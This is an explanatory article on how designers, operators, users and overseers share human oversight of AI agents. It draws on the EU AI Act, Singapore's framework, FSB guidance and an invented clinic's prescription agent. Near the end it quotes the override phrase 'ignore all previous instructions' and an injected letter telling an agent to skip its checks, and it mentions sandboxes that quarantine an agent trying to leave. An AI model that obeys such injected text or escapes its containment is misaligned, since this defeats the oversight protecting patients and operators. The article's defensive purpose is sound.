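# Human oversight of AI agents and the part played by designers, operators and affected people

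## What AI agents do, who is involved and what oversight means

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that change something outside it. It might edit a record, send a message or spend money. Human oversight is the work people do to keep those actions within acceptable bounds. They set limits beforehand, approve particular steps, watch the agent run, and stop it or undo what it did. Several parties share this work. One company builds the agent and another organisation deploys it. Someone there gives it tasks, someone (often the same person) watches it, and the results affect other people. How effective the oversight is depends on what each party can do and when.

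### From answering to acting

A chatbot answers questions, and the person who reads the answer decides what to do next. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the tools that agents work with, gives the example of investment. A language model, the software that produces a chatbot's text, can describe an investment strategy, whereas an agent can place the trades. The model may be the same in both cases, but the agent has other software around it, such as tools for placing trades.

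*Trustworthy agents in practice*, an explainer from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs to ask a person. Suppose a user asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent plans the steps (read each photo, pull out the amount and vendor, choose a category, submit) and works through them until the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no information about the cap, so it asks the user whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. Once the user agrees, it reads the policy, adjusts its plan and continues.

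*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, defines agents by the way they revise their behaviour as their observations change. Neither a single call to a model nor a fixed automation script does this.

Anthropic lists four components of an agent: the model, the "harness" of instructions and guardrails around it, the tools, and the environment in which the agent runs, including the files and systems it can reach. This matters for oversight because different people control different components. A laboratory trains the model, but the organisation that connects the agent to its payroll system greatly influences how much damage a mistake can do.

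### A clinic, its agent and five parties

In an invented example, a clinic runs an agent that handles requests for repeat prescriptions. The agent can read patients' records, renew a prescription, refuse it, refer the request to a doctor, and message the patient. A man asks for more of his blood thinner. The agent plans to check that the prescription is valid and that his last check-up was recent enough. It opens his record and finds both in order, but it also finds a two-week-old hospital letter that mentions a stomach ulcer. The agent therefore changes its plan, refers the request to the doctor and tells the man that the doctor will be in touch. If it had missed the letter, it would have sent the renewal to a pharmacy within seconds.

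In January 2026 Utah began letting a company called Doctronic renew prescriptions through an AI chatbot, under a scheme that lets the state waive laws for companies testing new technology. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about medical history, checks a national pharmacy database, then either renews the prescription or passes the patient to a doctor, according to AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The list of about 190 medicines includes blood thinners, and Alan Smith, the head of the state's medical licensing board, raised the danger of renewing these for a patient who has developed an ulcer since the last prescription.

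The agent seems to have done a modest share of the work so far. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an essay on a personal site, cites an October report by the Utah radio station KUER that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests between January and September. The count does not show what happened to the rest, but the head of Utah's AI office told AP that the system often passed uncontroversial decisions to doctors.

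In the invented clinic, the designers are the software company that built the prescription agent and the laboratory that trained the model inside it. The EU's AI Act calls a firm a "provider" if it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service. Technical papers mostly use "developer". The operator is the clinic itself, which the Act calls the "deployer". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) summarises the Act's definition of a deployer as the organisation that uses the system under its own authority.

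The user is the practice nurse who gives the agent each morning's requests and tells it what to do with them. The overseer is the doctor the clinic has assigned to check the agent's work, take the cases it refers and switch it off if necessary. Affected persons are people who experience the results of the agent's work but do not direct it. Here they are mainly patients, but they also include a daughter who manages her father's pills.

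The boundaries between these roles are not always clear. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define the user as whoever makes the initial request, who may be another AI agent. By that definition Doctronic's patients are users, since they type their requests into the chatbot. In the invented clinic, patients write to the clinic and the nurse instructs the agent, so the nurse is the user.

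The user and the overseer are also often the same person. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that commercial agents ask their users for approval as they run, so someone trying to get a job done must also judge whether each step is safe. Baum and Laux see a conflict of interest here. They suggest that someone further away review the overall pattern of decisions when a second overseer on the spot is impractical. For example, if the nurse had to oversee the agent alone, a doctor from another practice could review a month of its renewals.

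### Control and participation

Control is the power to change what the agent does, while participation is a say in whether and how an organisation uses it. A person can have one without the other. The clinic's doctor can block a renewal even if nobody asked her whether the clinic should buy the agent. The clinic might also consult a panel of patients before the purchase, and the panel might persuade it never to let the agent refuse a request without a doctor's involvement. The panel would then have influenced how the clinic uses the agent, but no single patient could stop a mistaken renewal as a result.

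Utah shows the split. During the programme's first phase, doctors reviewed every refill order, so they had control over individual prescriptions. But the state's medical licensing board learned of the programme from the news, and eleven of its members wrote to the state in March to ask for a halt. Smith, speaking for himself, told AP that the answer amounted to "no, you don't have a say in it". A board of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the programme. Several medicines, including one for irregular heartbeats, have come off the list in response to safety concerns, so critics may have had some effect without any formal channel, though such an effect depends on the goodwill of whoever runs the programme.

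Control can also be purely formal. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. The clinic's doctor would be in that position if every renewal carried her name but she saw them only in a weekly list.

### In, on and out of the loop

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when its operation, its output or the context of its use creates a risk. They judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to assign the job and train someone for it, so a colleague who happens to notice an error is not exercising oversight. They also distinguish doing a task from overseeing it. A radiologist who reads a scan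 with an AI tool is doing the task, while a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses is overseeing it.

The common terms for the overseer's position refer to the loop in which the agent works. With a human in the loop, the agent waits for a person's decision before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person who is watching steps in. Baum and Laux compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch. If the renewals stop when the doctor goes to lunch, she was in the loop; if they continue, she was on it at best. With the human out of the loop, the agent acts independently, perhaps after some initial guidance. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives this last definition and recommends a human in the loop where decisions are far apart and a human on the loop where people may be too slow to decide each time.

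These positions apply to individual decisions, so one system can mix them. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver overrides it. The clinic could require the doctor's approval for every refusal, hold each renewal for an hour so that she can cancel it, and let the agent send check-up reminders with nobody watching.

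Oversight can prevent less when it comes after an agent has acted. Under the Utah pilot's design, as Nonalgorithmic describes it, doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. From then on the system works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. The first stage puts a doctor in the loop. In the second, a doctor who finds a mistake the next day cannot prevent it, but she can warn the patient and get the rules changed for the next one. Baum and Laux still count such delayed review as a form of being on the loop, which they call "asynchronous". They add an "anticipatory" form, in which people set the agent's limits before it runs and revise them in the light of what it does. The labels are coherent, but they stretch the phrase "on the loop" a long way, since an asynchronous review may come only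 after the patient has taken the tablet.

A person can be in the loop without paying attention. Someone who approves every renewal without reading it may be showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there are signs that it is wrong. Baum and Laux do not count such a person as an overseer, because they reserve the word for someone who is prepared and able to monitor the process from outside and intervene. Mitchell and colleagues use it more broadly to include users who approve an agent's actions, which is closer to how most products work. Under either definition, it is hard to judge how much oversight an approval button provides without knowing what the person using it can see and do.

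### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues offer a finer scale, based on the user's role in the work. The agent's autonomy increases with each of the five levels. Autonomy here means the extent to which the agent's designers intended it to operate without the user. The clinic's nurse could be the user at any level.

| Level and role | What the user does | The nurse at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
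| 1. Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request and carries out its own suggestions only after approval | Handles the requests herself and has the agent summarise records |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, edits the agent's plan, can take over at any time | Keeps the complicated patients and gives the agent the others |
| 3. Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, can pause the agent and ask for changes, may be unable to take over directly | Answers the agent's questions about patients with overdue blood tests |
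| 4. Approver | Responds only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires sign-off | Hears from the agent only when it is about to refuse a request |
| 5. Observer | Reads the activity log and can shut the agent off | Has a list of finished requests and a stop button |

The word "operator" can be confusing here because Feng and colleagues use it to mean a person who steers the work by hand. In the sense defined earlier, the operator is the clinic at all five levels.

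Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision. They illustrate this with a research task at all five levels, keeping the same model and tools and changing only the user's part. A very capable agent can therefore be at level 1 if its designers make it ask before each action. They distinguish autonomy from agency, which they say depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day unsupervised. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as part of agency. Designers can decide who must approve an action, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the action. For example, requiring a doctor's approval doesn't make a drug easier to recall once it has been dispensed.

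The scale has two gaps. Mitchell and colleagues object that descriptions of the user's changing role leave out the mental effort each role demands. For example, an approver who hears from the agent once an hour must still reconstruct its plan, what it has already done and what might follow. The scale also covers only users, so the position of the clinic's patients is the same in every row of the table.

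### Why agents are harder to oversee

The overseer of a system that produces a single output, such as a risk score, has one thing to check before anybody acts on it. An agent produces a stream of intermediate actions, and Mitchell and colleagues observe that these arrive faster than people can meaningfully review them and that early errors carry over into later steps. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, add that there may be no obvious point at which to step in. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of a researcher's correspondence every hour. If she checks each one, she loses the benefit of having the agent, but a periodic look at the overall pattern is too coarse to catch a breach of confidence in one reply. Consistent with this account, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found some form of human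 involvement in 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool) on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic also classed 0.8% of tool calls as irreversible, or about 8,000 in a sample of just under a million. However, the company's own model classified the calls, and nearly half came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version of a file. The share would presumably be higher in a clinic, where nobody can undo a patient reading a message or swallowing a tablet.

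## How laws and guidance divide duties among designers, operators and users

In December 2023 OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a non-binding white paper that divided responsibility for an agent among the model's developer, the deployer of the system built on it, and the user. Yonadav Shavit and his co-authors proposed seven practices, including checking that an agent suits its task, requiring approval for some actions and keeping a way to shut it down. They wanted at least one human party to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes.

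Later frameworks divide duties among roughly the same parties. Of the main ones, only the EU's AI Act is legally binding, and its oversight duties do not yet apply. Singapore's framework for agents, the Singapore Consensus and the Financial Stability Board's guidance for banks are voluntary, though they deal with agents much more directly than the Act does.

### When an agent is high-risk under the AI Act

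The AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by their intended purpose and has no category for agents, so the same agent can be high-risk in one job and lightly regulated in another. The Act's human oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems.

A system is high-risk in either of two cases. The first is when it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU safety law covers and that an outside body must assess before sale, as with many medical devices. The second is when its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit scoring, access to essential public services, policing and migration. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person's assessment. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people.

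The law classifies an agent more by its purpose than by what its tools would let it do. An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, while one that only books their interviews probably isn't. A coding agent usually falls outside the high-risk category, even if it has the access to delete a company's customer database.

The clinic's prescription agent would probably count as a product. EU law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and software that informs treatment decisions usually needs an outside assessment. If the clinic instead buys a general office assistant and uses it to renew prescriptions, the clinic could legally become the designer, even if it wrote none of the code. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

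The Act originally set starting dates of August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The oversight duties therefore won't apply to a hiring agent for more than a year, or to the clinic's agent, if it is a medical device, for nearly two. Agents already on the market by then will be subject to the duties only once their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate final deadline. It isn't obvious whether replacing an agent's model would be a significant change.

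### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 binds the designer, although most of it describes the overseer. The designer must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with suitable interface tools. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The system must enable the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

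- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Under Article 14, the clinic's doctor needs more than a stop button. If the agent's summary of a patient omits the hospital letter about his ulcer, she can't detect the anomaly from the summary alone, and a designer who gave her nothing else to look at would have trouble showing compliance. But the article's wording suits a system that produces output for someone to act on. An agent's output may already be an action, and the overseer can't always reverse it. Article 14 also doesn't require an agent to wait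 for approval, so a designer could try to satisfy it with a doctor on the loop, provided she has a realistic chance to intervene.

Designers can build these measures into the system where that is technically feasible, identify measures for the operator to carry out, or do both. The software company might make the agent display every document from the past month beside each renewal, or it might write in the manual that a doctor must read those documents herself. The second option leaves most of the work to the clinic.

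Article 26 sets out the operator's duties. The first paragraph requires the clinic to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the designer's instructions. The second requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A receptionist with the stop button would lack the competence, and a junior doctor who needed the practice manager's permission to pause the agent would lack the authority.

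The Act does not specify how many cases one overseer can handle, and Article 26 leaves operators free to organise their own resources when they carry out the designer's measures. The rules are more exact for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. In most cases, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

Few duties remain for the user. The nurse works under the clinic's authority, so her duties come from her employer and her profession, and someone who runs an agent for purely personal purposes isn't a deployer. Other provisions require some operators to inform workers and assess effects on fundamental rights before use (Articles 26(7) and 27). For the uses in Annex III, affected people must also receive notice and sometimes an explanation (Articles 26(11) and 86).

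Designers and operators that breach these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. The fines fall on the organisation, so the doctor is not liable under the Act merely because she was the overseer.

### Singapore's framework and its four dimensions

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is for operators, meaning organisations that want to deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026 and presents it as guidance in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, with an update on 5 June, after comments from more than 60 companies.

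The framework has four dimensions. The first is to assess and bound the risks upfront, which means an organisation decides whether a task suits an agent and limits the agent's tools, data and freedom to plan. The second is to make humans meaningfully accountable by allocating responsibilities and deciding which actions need a person's approval. The third is technical controls and processes, which cover testing before release, gradual rollout, monitoring and managing later changes. The fourth is end-user responsibility, which means telling users what the agent can do, what data it can reach and what they are responsible for, and training them so that they keep the skills to do the work without the agent.

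IMDA treats these as a cycle, so an organisation that finds an anomaly during monitoring should return to its risk assessment. The assessment differs from the AI Act's test. The organisation judges how bad an error would be from the field, the agent's access to sensitive data, its power to change records and how easily its actions can be reversed. It judges how likely an error is from the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the agent's exposure to outside systems. The coding agent that can delete a database is a serious risk by these criteria, whatever its purpose.

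A case study from May 2026 applies all four dimensions to OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people instruct through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack. OpenClaw came with few security controls, and IMDA advises against running it unmodified where it could reach sensitive data or money. IMDA prefers several narrow agents to one with unrestricted access. It wants the surrounding software to enforce human approval where possible, because an agent may "forget" an approval rule that exists only in its written instructions. It also recommends training staff in the risks and testing the restrictions before launch by attempting forbidden actions. The advice seems sensible, but the case study doesn't measure how much safer it makes an OpenClaw deployment.

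### Responsibility inside and outside the organisation

IMDA divides responsibility within the organisation among four groups. Leaders set the goals, the permitted uses and the route for escalating problems. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent and teach people to use it. Cybersecurity teams define baseline protections and attack the system to find weaknesses. Users follow the usage policy, attend training and report faults promptly. As a rule of thumb, users shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. If the clinic's nurse can't open psychiatric notes, an agent working for her shouldn't be able to either.

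PwC Singapore, for example, divides responsibility for a system that drafts internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for whether the application is appropriate and has suitable oversight. The technology risk team advises on controls, and an internal development group called the AI Factory builds the system and handles changes to the underlying model. Subject specialists must review and approve each draft before anyone relies on it. Users do not have to manage model updates, and they would be poorly placed to notice if one had changed the agent's behaviour. The case study gives no figures on mistakes caught or missed, so it does not show whether the arrangement works.

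Version 1.5 distinguishes six roles outside the organisation: model developers, platform providers, companies that build systems or apps, suppliers of tools, deployers and end users. One organisation may hold several of these roles. The framework can't impose duties on any of them, so it relies on the operator to do so through contracts. The clinic should settle security arrangements, performance guarantees and data protection with its supplier, and ask it to disclose the agent's capabilities and provide features such as logs of every tool call. If the supplier refuses, IMDA recommends looking for another product, building one in-house or narrowing the task, for example by cutting off access to sensitive data.

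A large customer such as a bank can make logging a condition of purchase, but a clinic with four doctors will mostly get the supplier's standard terms, and it can hardly build a prescription agent itself. The AI Act's duties on designers matter most to small operators like this, who have little power to bargain for what those duties require.

The framework is more specific than the Act about when an agent should stop and ask for approval. IMDA suggests checkpoints for high-stakes actions, including final decisions in fields such as healthcare and law, and for irreversible ones, such as deleting data permanently, making payments or sending communications. It also suggests them for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, and at any limits users set for themselves, such as a maximum purchase price. If the approval system fails or no supervisor can be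 reached, the agent shouldn't proceed.

Human oversight is also Principle 10, the last of the principles for managing the risks of agents in the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) produced the consensus after a conference in May of AI companies, government institutes, academics and civil society. Their companion report on agents places human oversight in the operation and monitoring stage, next to runtime assurance (checks while the agent runs), interruptibility and legibility. This grouping makes sense because an overseer needs to be able to understand and interrupt the agent. The principles state good practice, and the consensus describes itself as scientific and "not a policy document".

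Bengio and colleagues conclude that responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and that no single actor can ensure an agent's safety. This supports the Singapore framework's basic approach, but the support is not wholly independent, because IMDA had a seat on the report's steering committee and staff among its writing coordinators. The report also notes that leading developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI, so the people in charge may struggle to verify the oversight system itself. A simple chain from designer to overseer leaves out this difficulty.

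### When a bank's agent must ask for approval

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international standard-setter for finance, offered a draft "menu of 12 sound practices" for AI that banks and other financial institutions could apply (FSB, 2026). TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) described the draft as non-binding. The practices range from board-level strategy to cybersecurity, and Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists human oversight among those for managing an AI system over its lifetime. The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026.

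In the draft, the FSB judged it impractical for people to monitor agents' decisions in real time as the use of agents grows, so a firm has to choose when a person decides.

In its final text, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters story. The FSB also describes more intensive oversight as critical in higher-risk uses. According to Infocom, a Greek technology publication, the intensity should depend on how material and risky the use is and how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is. The CNA story adds that the FSB dropped earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees".

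The firm must then turn these criteria into conditions an agent can apply. TechCentral reported that the June draft gave the example of human approval for financial transactions above certain thresholds. A bank might let an agent refund card fees of up to £50, send larger refunds to a member of staff and require two people to approve a transfer to a new account abroad. The bank would set these figures itself. It would also need to revisit the conditions, because an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026) quotes this point from the final report.

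The draft extends responsibility up to the board. Directors and senior managers set the boundaries, which could include a ban on fully automated decisions in critical areas. The FSB also suggests the "three lines of defence" that banks already use, in which the business unit assesses its own agent, a separate risk function may check that assessment, and auditors give independent assurance. People who audit, test or evaluate the system must be independent of those who developed it. The person who gives approval is therefore not the only check, because others must ask whether the trigger was sensible and whether she could have applied it properly.

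Banks also depend on their suppliers. The FSB warns that a supplier may change the model underneath an AI product without adequate notice, leaving the bank unaware that the product's performance or risks have changed. An approval threshold set before the change may no longer be suitable. According to Infocom, the final guidance has a separate practice on dependence on outside AI suppliers. But the guidance is voluntary and addressed to banks, so it can't require suppliers to give notice.

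### Two frameworks at the clinic

The table applies the AI Act and Singapore's framework to the prescription agent. It assumes that the agent is high-risk and that the Act's duties have begun to apply.

| Party | EU AI Act (binding) | IMDA's framework (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|
| Software company (designer) | Must make the agent understandable, and give the doctor ways to override and stop it | Should provide whatever disclosures, logs and access controls the clinic secures by contract |
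| Clinic (operator) | Must follow the instructions and assign a competent, trained doctor with authority and support | Should limit the agent, allocate responsibilities, set checkpoints and audit approvals |
| Nurse (user) | Has no separate duty under the oversight articles | Should follow the usage policy, attend training and report faults |
| Doctor (overseer) | Must receive the means to oversee, but has no duty in her own name | Remains accountable, together with the clinic |
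| Patient (affected person) | Has no right to notice or an explanation under Articles 26(11) and 86, which cover only the uses in Annex III | Receives information if he uses the agent himself |

Suppose the agent overlooks the hospital letter and is about to renew the blood thinner. The doctor may have every ability listed in Article 14 of the AI Act and still be too late to stop the renewal, because it reaches the pharmacy within seconds and the Act doesn't say that it must wait. The designer would have to infer from the general duty to minimise risks to health that a pause was necessary. A court or regulator might agree, but the clinic has no specific rule to cite beforehand.

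Singapore's framework would probably call for a human to approve this renewal, because it is a healthcare decision and the agent can't undo it once the man has taken the tablets. But the same reasoning applies to every other renewal. If the clinic receives 200 requests a day, the doctor has to approve all 200, and IMDA warns that continuous human oversight of all agents' work becomes impractical at scale. The clinic could send her only requests that involve risky medicines or unusual records, but it would then rely on the agent, or on other software, to recognise an unusual record, which the agent failed to do in this case.

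Neither framework limits the doctor's workload or sets a minimum time for each decision. They also don't give the patient a way to stop a renewal before it goes out, although he may be the only person involved who remembers that he has an ulcer.

### Whether the overseer ends up with the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) includes the case of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where much of the blame fell on the operators. They did not realise that a valve had stuck open and that the reactor was losing coolant, because a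 light on the control panel showed only that the valve had been commanded to close.

The legal scholar Melanie Fink uses the term "liability sponge" for an overseer who takes on legal responsibility that would otherwise fall on the organisations behind the system. On this view, requiring human oversight can make matters worse, because it guarantees that there will be someone to hold responsible when things go wrong. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn about people who are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

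In a clinic, a doctor might approve 60 prescription renewals between appointments, each with a summary listing the patient's record as in order. One is for a man with an ulcer, who then has a serious bleed. The doctor's name is on the approval. The supplier can point out that a doctor checked the request, and the clinic can point out that it assigned a qualified person.

Defenders of the AI Act can reasonably reply that its duties fall on those two organisations. The designer had to make the agent's limitations visible and the anomaly detectable. The clinic had to give the doctor training, authority and support, and expecting her to fit 60 approvals between appointments doesn't seem like support. Either organisation can be fined even if the doctor was careless. The clinic must also follow the instructions, so if the manual requires a doctor to read each patient's recent letters, giving her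 ten seconds per patient doesn't meet that duty. This is a real improvement on a rule that requires only a human signature.

The reply holds for the Act's own penalties but not for much else. The doctor can still face her employer, her licensing body or a negligence claim, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 reduces her liability in those cases when the designer or the clinic has failed in its duties. She could use their failures in her defence, but she would have to prove them, and they would hold most of the evidence. The option of assigning oversight measures to the operator also lets each party pass work down. The company writes a demanding manual, the clinic circulates it to staff, and the doctor signs to confirm she has read it, so a regulator that looked only at documents might find everything in order.

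Automation bias, the tendency to over-trust automated systems, is a particular weak point. Article 14 requires the designer to enable the overseer to remain aware of this bias, but people who are aware of it can still be affected by it. If the doctor receives only training that warns her about the bias, that training could later count against her, because it would show that she knew of the risk when she approved the renewal.

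The voluntary frameworks offer less protection. IMDA states that the organisations deploying agents and "the humans who oversee them" remain accountable, so the doctor is accountable alongside the clinic, although the clinic decides how much time she has. IMDA does ask for meaningful oversight, and it recommends tracking how often overseers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. These figures could protect her, because if every doctor at the clinic approves a renewal in four seconds, the clinic's arrangements are presumably at fault. But IMDA also suggests looking for "outlier" overseers whose decisions differ markedly from the norm, which in a clinic where everyone rushes would single out a doctor who takes the time to read the letters.

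So the objection is too strong if it means that these rules make the overseer the only responsible party, and the AI Act in particular does the opposite on paper. But it still fairly describes what could happen to the doctor, especially before the Act's duties start or where an agent isn't high-risk. A record of how many requests reached her in an hour, and what the agent showed her for each one, would help an inquiry decide whether she was careless or had an impossible job. The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it doesn't specifically require a system like the clinic's to record the overseer's workload.

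## Setting an agent's limits before it starts work

The clinic can prevent some mistakes before its agent handles any requests. It can decide which records the agent may open, which medicines it may renew and how many renewals it may send in a day. If the agent has no way to renew blood thinners, it can't renew them by mistake for the man with an ulcer, even if no doctor is watching. His request would go to a doctor instead, so the limit also leaves doctors with some of the work the clinic wanted the agent to do.

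### Access rights, tools and caps

Least privilege is the long-standing computer security principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. IMDA applies it to an agent's tools as well as its data. For example, a coding assistant that already has the latest software documentation may not need to search the web. Permission to read is much less dangerous than permission to write. The clinic's agent has to read hospital letters and test results but has no reason to edit them.

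An operator can list the tools an agent may call and block all others, so the operator doesn't have to think of every dangerous one. But a single tool on the list can allow a very wide range of actions. IMDA points out that an agent with control of a computer and browser can do whatever a person could do with them. The clinic would be safer with a tool that can only submit a renewal for a named patient than with one that can click anything on the doctor's screen.

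Some tasks may be off limits to an agent altogether. Dayos, an automation company, scored its internal IT requests by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles simple requests, including password resets, and these make up 60% of the total. It doesn't handle the riskiest 10%, such as security changes.

Caps limit how much an agent can do with the access it has. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent can use, the thresholds for expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer, set at the total base salary plus a margin. Protected hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow. The agent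 receives only reference codes, never salary figures or bank details, so nobody can trick it into revealing them. IMDA's account of the system gives no error figures. A ceiling on the total also wouldn't catch two employees receiving each other's pay.

A cap on volume works the same way. The clinic receives about 200 requests a day, so a limit of 50 renewals an hour would rarely delay ordinary requests, but it would stop a fault from sending thousands of renewals overnight.

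Operators can also run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with little or no connection to other systems. IMDA recommends this particularly for high-risk work such as running code. The clinic could use a sandbox to try the agent on copies of old requests, with no link to the pharmacy. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA platform that confines each agent to a sandbox and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave.

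### An identity for the agent

If the clinic's agent renews the blood thinner while logged in with the nurse's account, the records will show that she renewed it. IMDA recommends that each agent have a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically. The organisation should link this identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and record whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. An entry might read "prescription agent, for Nurse Patel, Dr Lewis responsible".

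An agent's permissions are tied to its identity. IMDA wants them to be narrow, to expire after a set time or session, and not to transfer to another agent. A central register of identities helps an organisation find and remove forgotten agents.

Current identity systems don't handle all of this well. They are mostly designed for a single individual with fixed permissions, but an agent may serve several people with different permissions, or start other agents to do part of its work. If the clinic's agent has a second agent read letters, the log needs to record who authorised both.

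An identity also doesn't settle who is legally responsible. Blycha and colleagues explain that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and that someone authorised it, but not whether the authority was validly granted or who is liable for what the agent did. If the practice manager issued the agent's credential without the power to delegate prescribing, every login would succeed even though the authority to prescribe was never validly granted.

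As a remedy, the paper proposes an independent registry that links each agent to a legal person, and machine-readable legal terms that software checks each time the agent acts. A registry would make it easier to find the responsible organisation, especially when agents from several companies deal with one another. But the design is untested, and the paper lists empirical validation among its open questions.

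### Whose instructions come first

An agent receives instructions from the laboratory that trained its model, the organisation that set it up and the person using it. When these conflict, the agent needs an order of priority.

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, calls this order the "chain of command". It uses "developer" to mean the customer who builds on OpenAI's model. Here, the software company and the clinic would share that role.

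| Level | Who sets it | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI; nobody else can override it | Stay within the agreed scope of the task |
| System | OpenAI, with variations by product or type of user | Apply extra safeguards for younger users |
| Developer | The software company or the clinic | Never renew opioids |
| User | The nurse | Deal with the diabetic patients first |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default that context can override | Write in a neutral tone |
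| No authority | Nobody; covers quoted text, files and tool results | A line in a scanned letter telling the agent to skip its checks |

If the nurse says she has checked an opioid prescription herself and tells the agent to renew it, the agent should refuse, because the developer's rule ranks above her instruction. OpenAI gives the example of a maths tutor whose developer allows it to give only hints. If a pupil types "ignore all previous instructions", the tutor should still give only hints.

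OpenAI has since revised its Model Spec, for instance to add principles for teenagers (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). The chain of command remains at its core, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

Anthropic uses the word "principals" for the parties whose instructions its Claude models follow, which are Anthropic, operators and users. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in the legal publication *Lawfare*, call this arrangement a "principal hierarchy". Anthropic's governing document for Claude, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), gives the three parties trust in roughly that order, but the ranking isn't strict. An operator can restrict what Claude does for users but can't direct it to work against them. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, give basic safety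 information when a life is at risk, refuse to manipulate users against their own interests, and never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

OpenAI protects users against developers mainly through rules that no developer can override, including a commitment that its models should never be used for manipulation. It otherwise gives developers broad latitude and trusts that those who are too restrictive will lose customers. Competition is weak protection for the nurse, because the clinic chose the software and she can't switch to a competitor's. Both documents also set out aims for the model's behaviour, which don't in themselves give her a legal claim.

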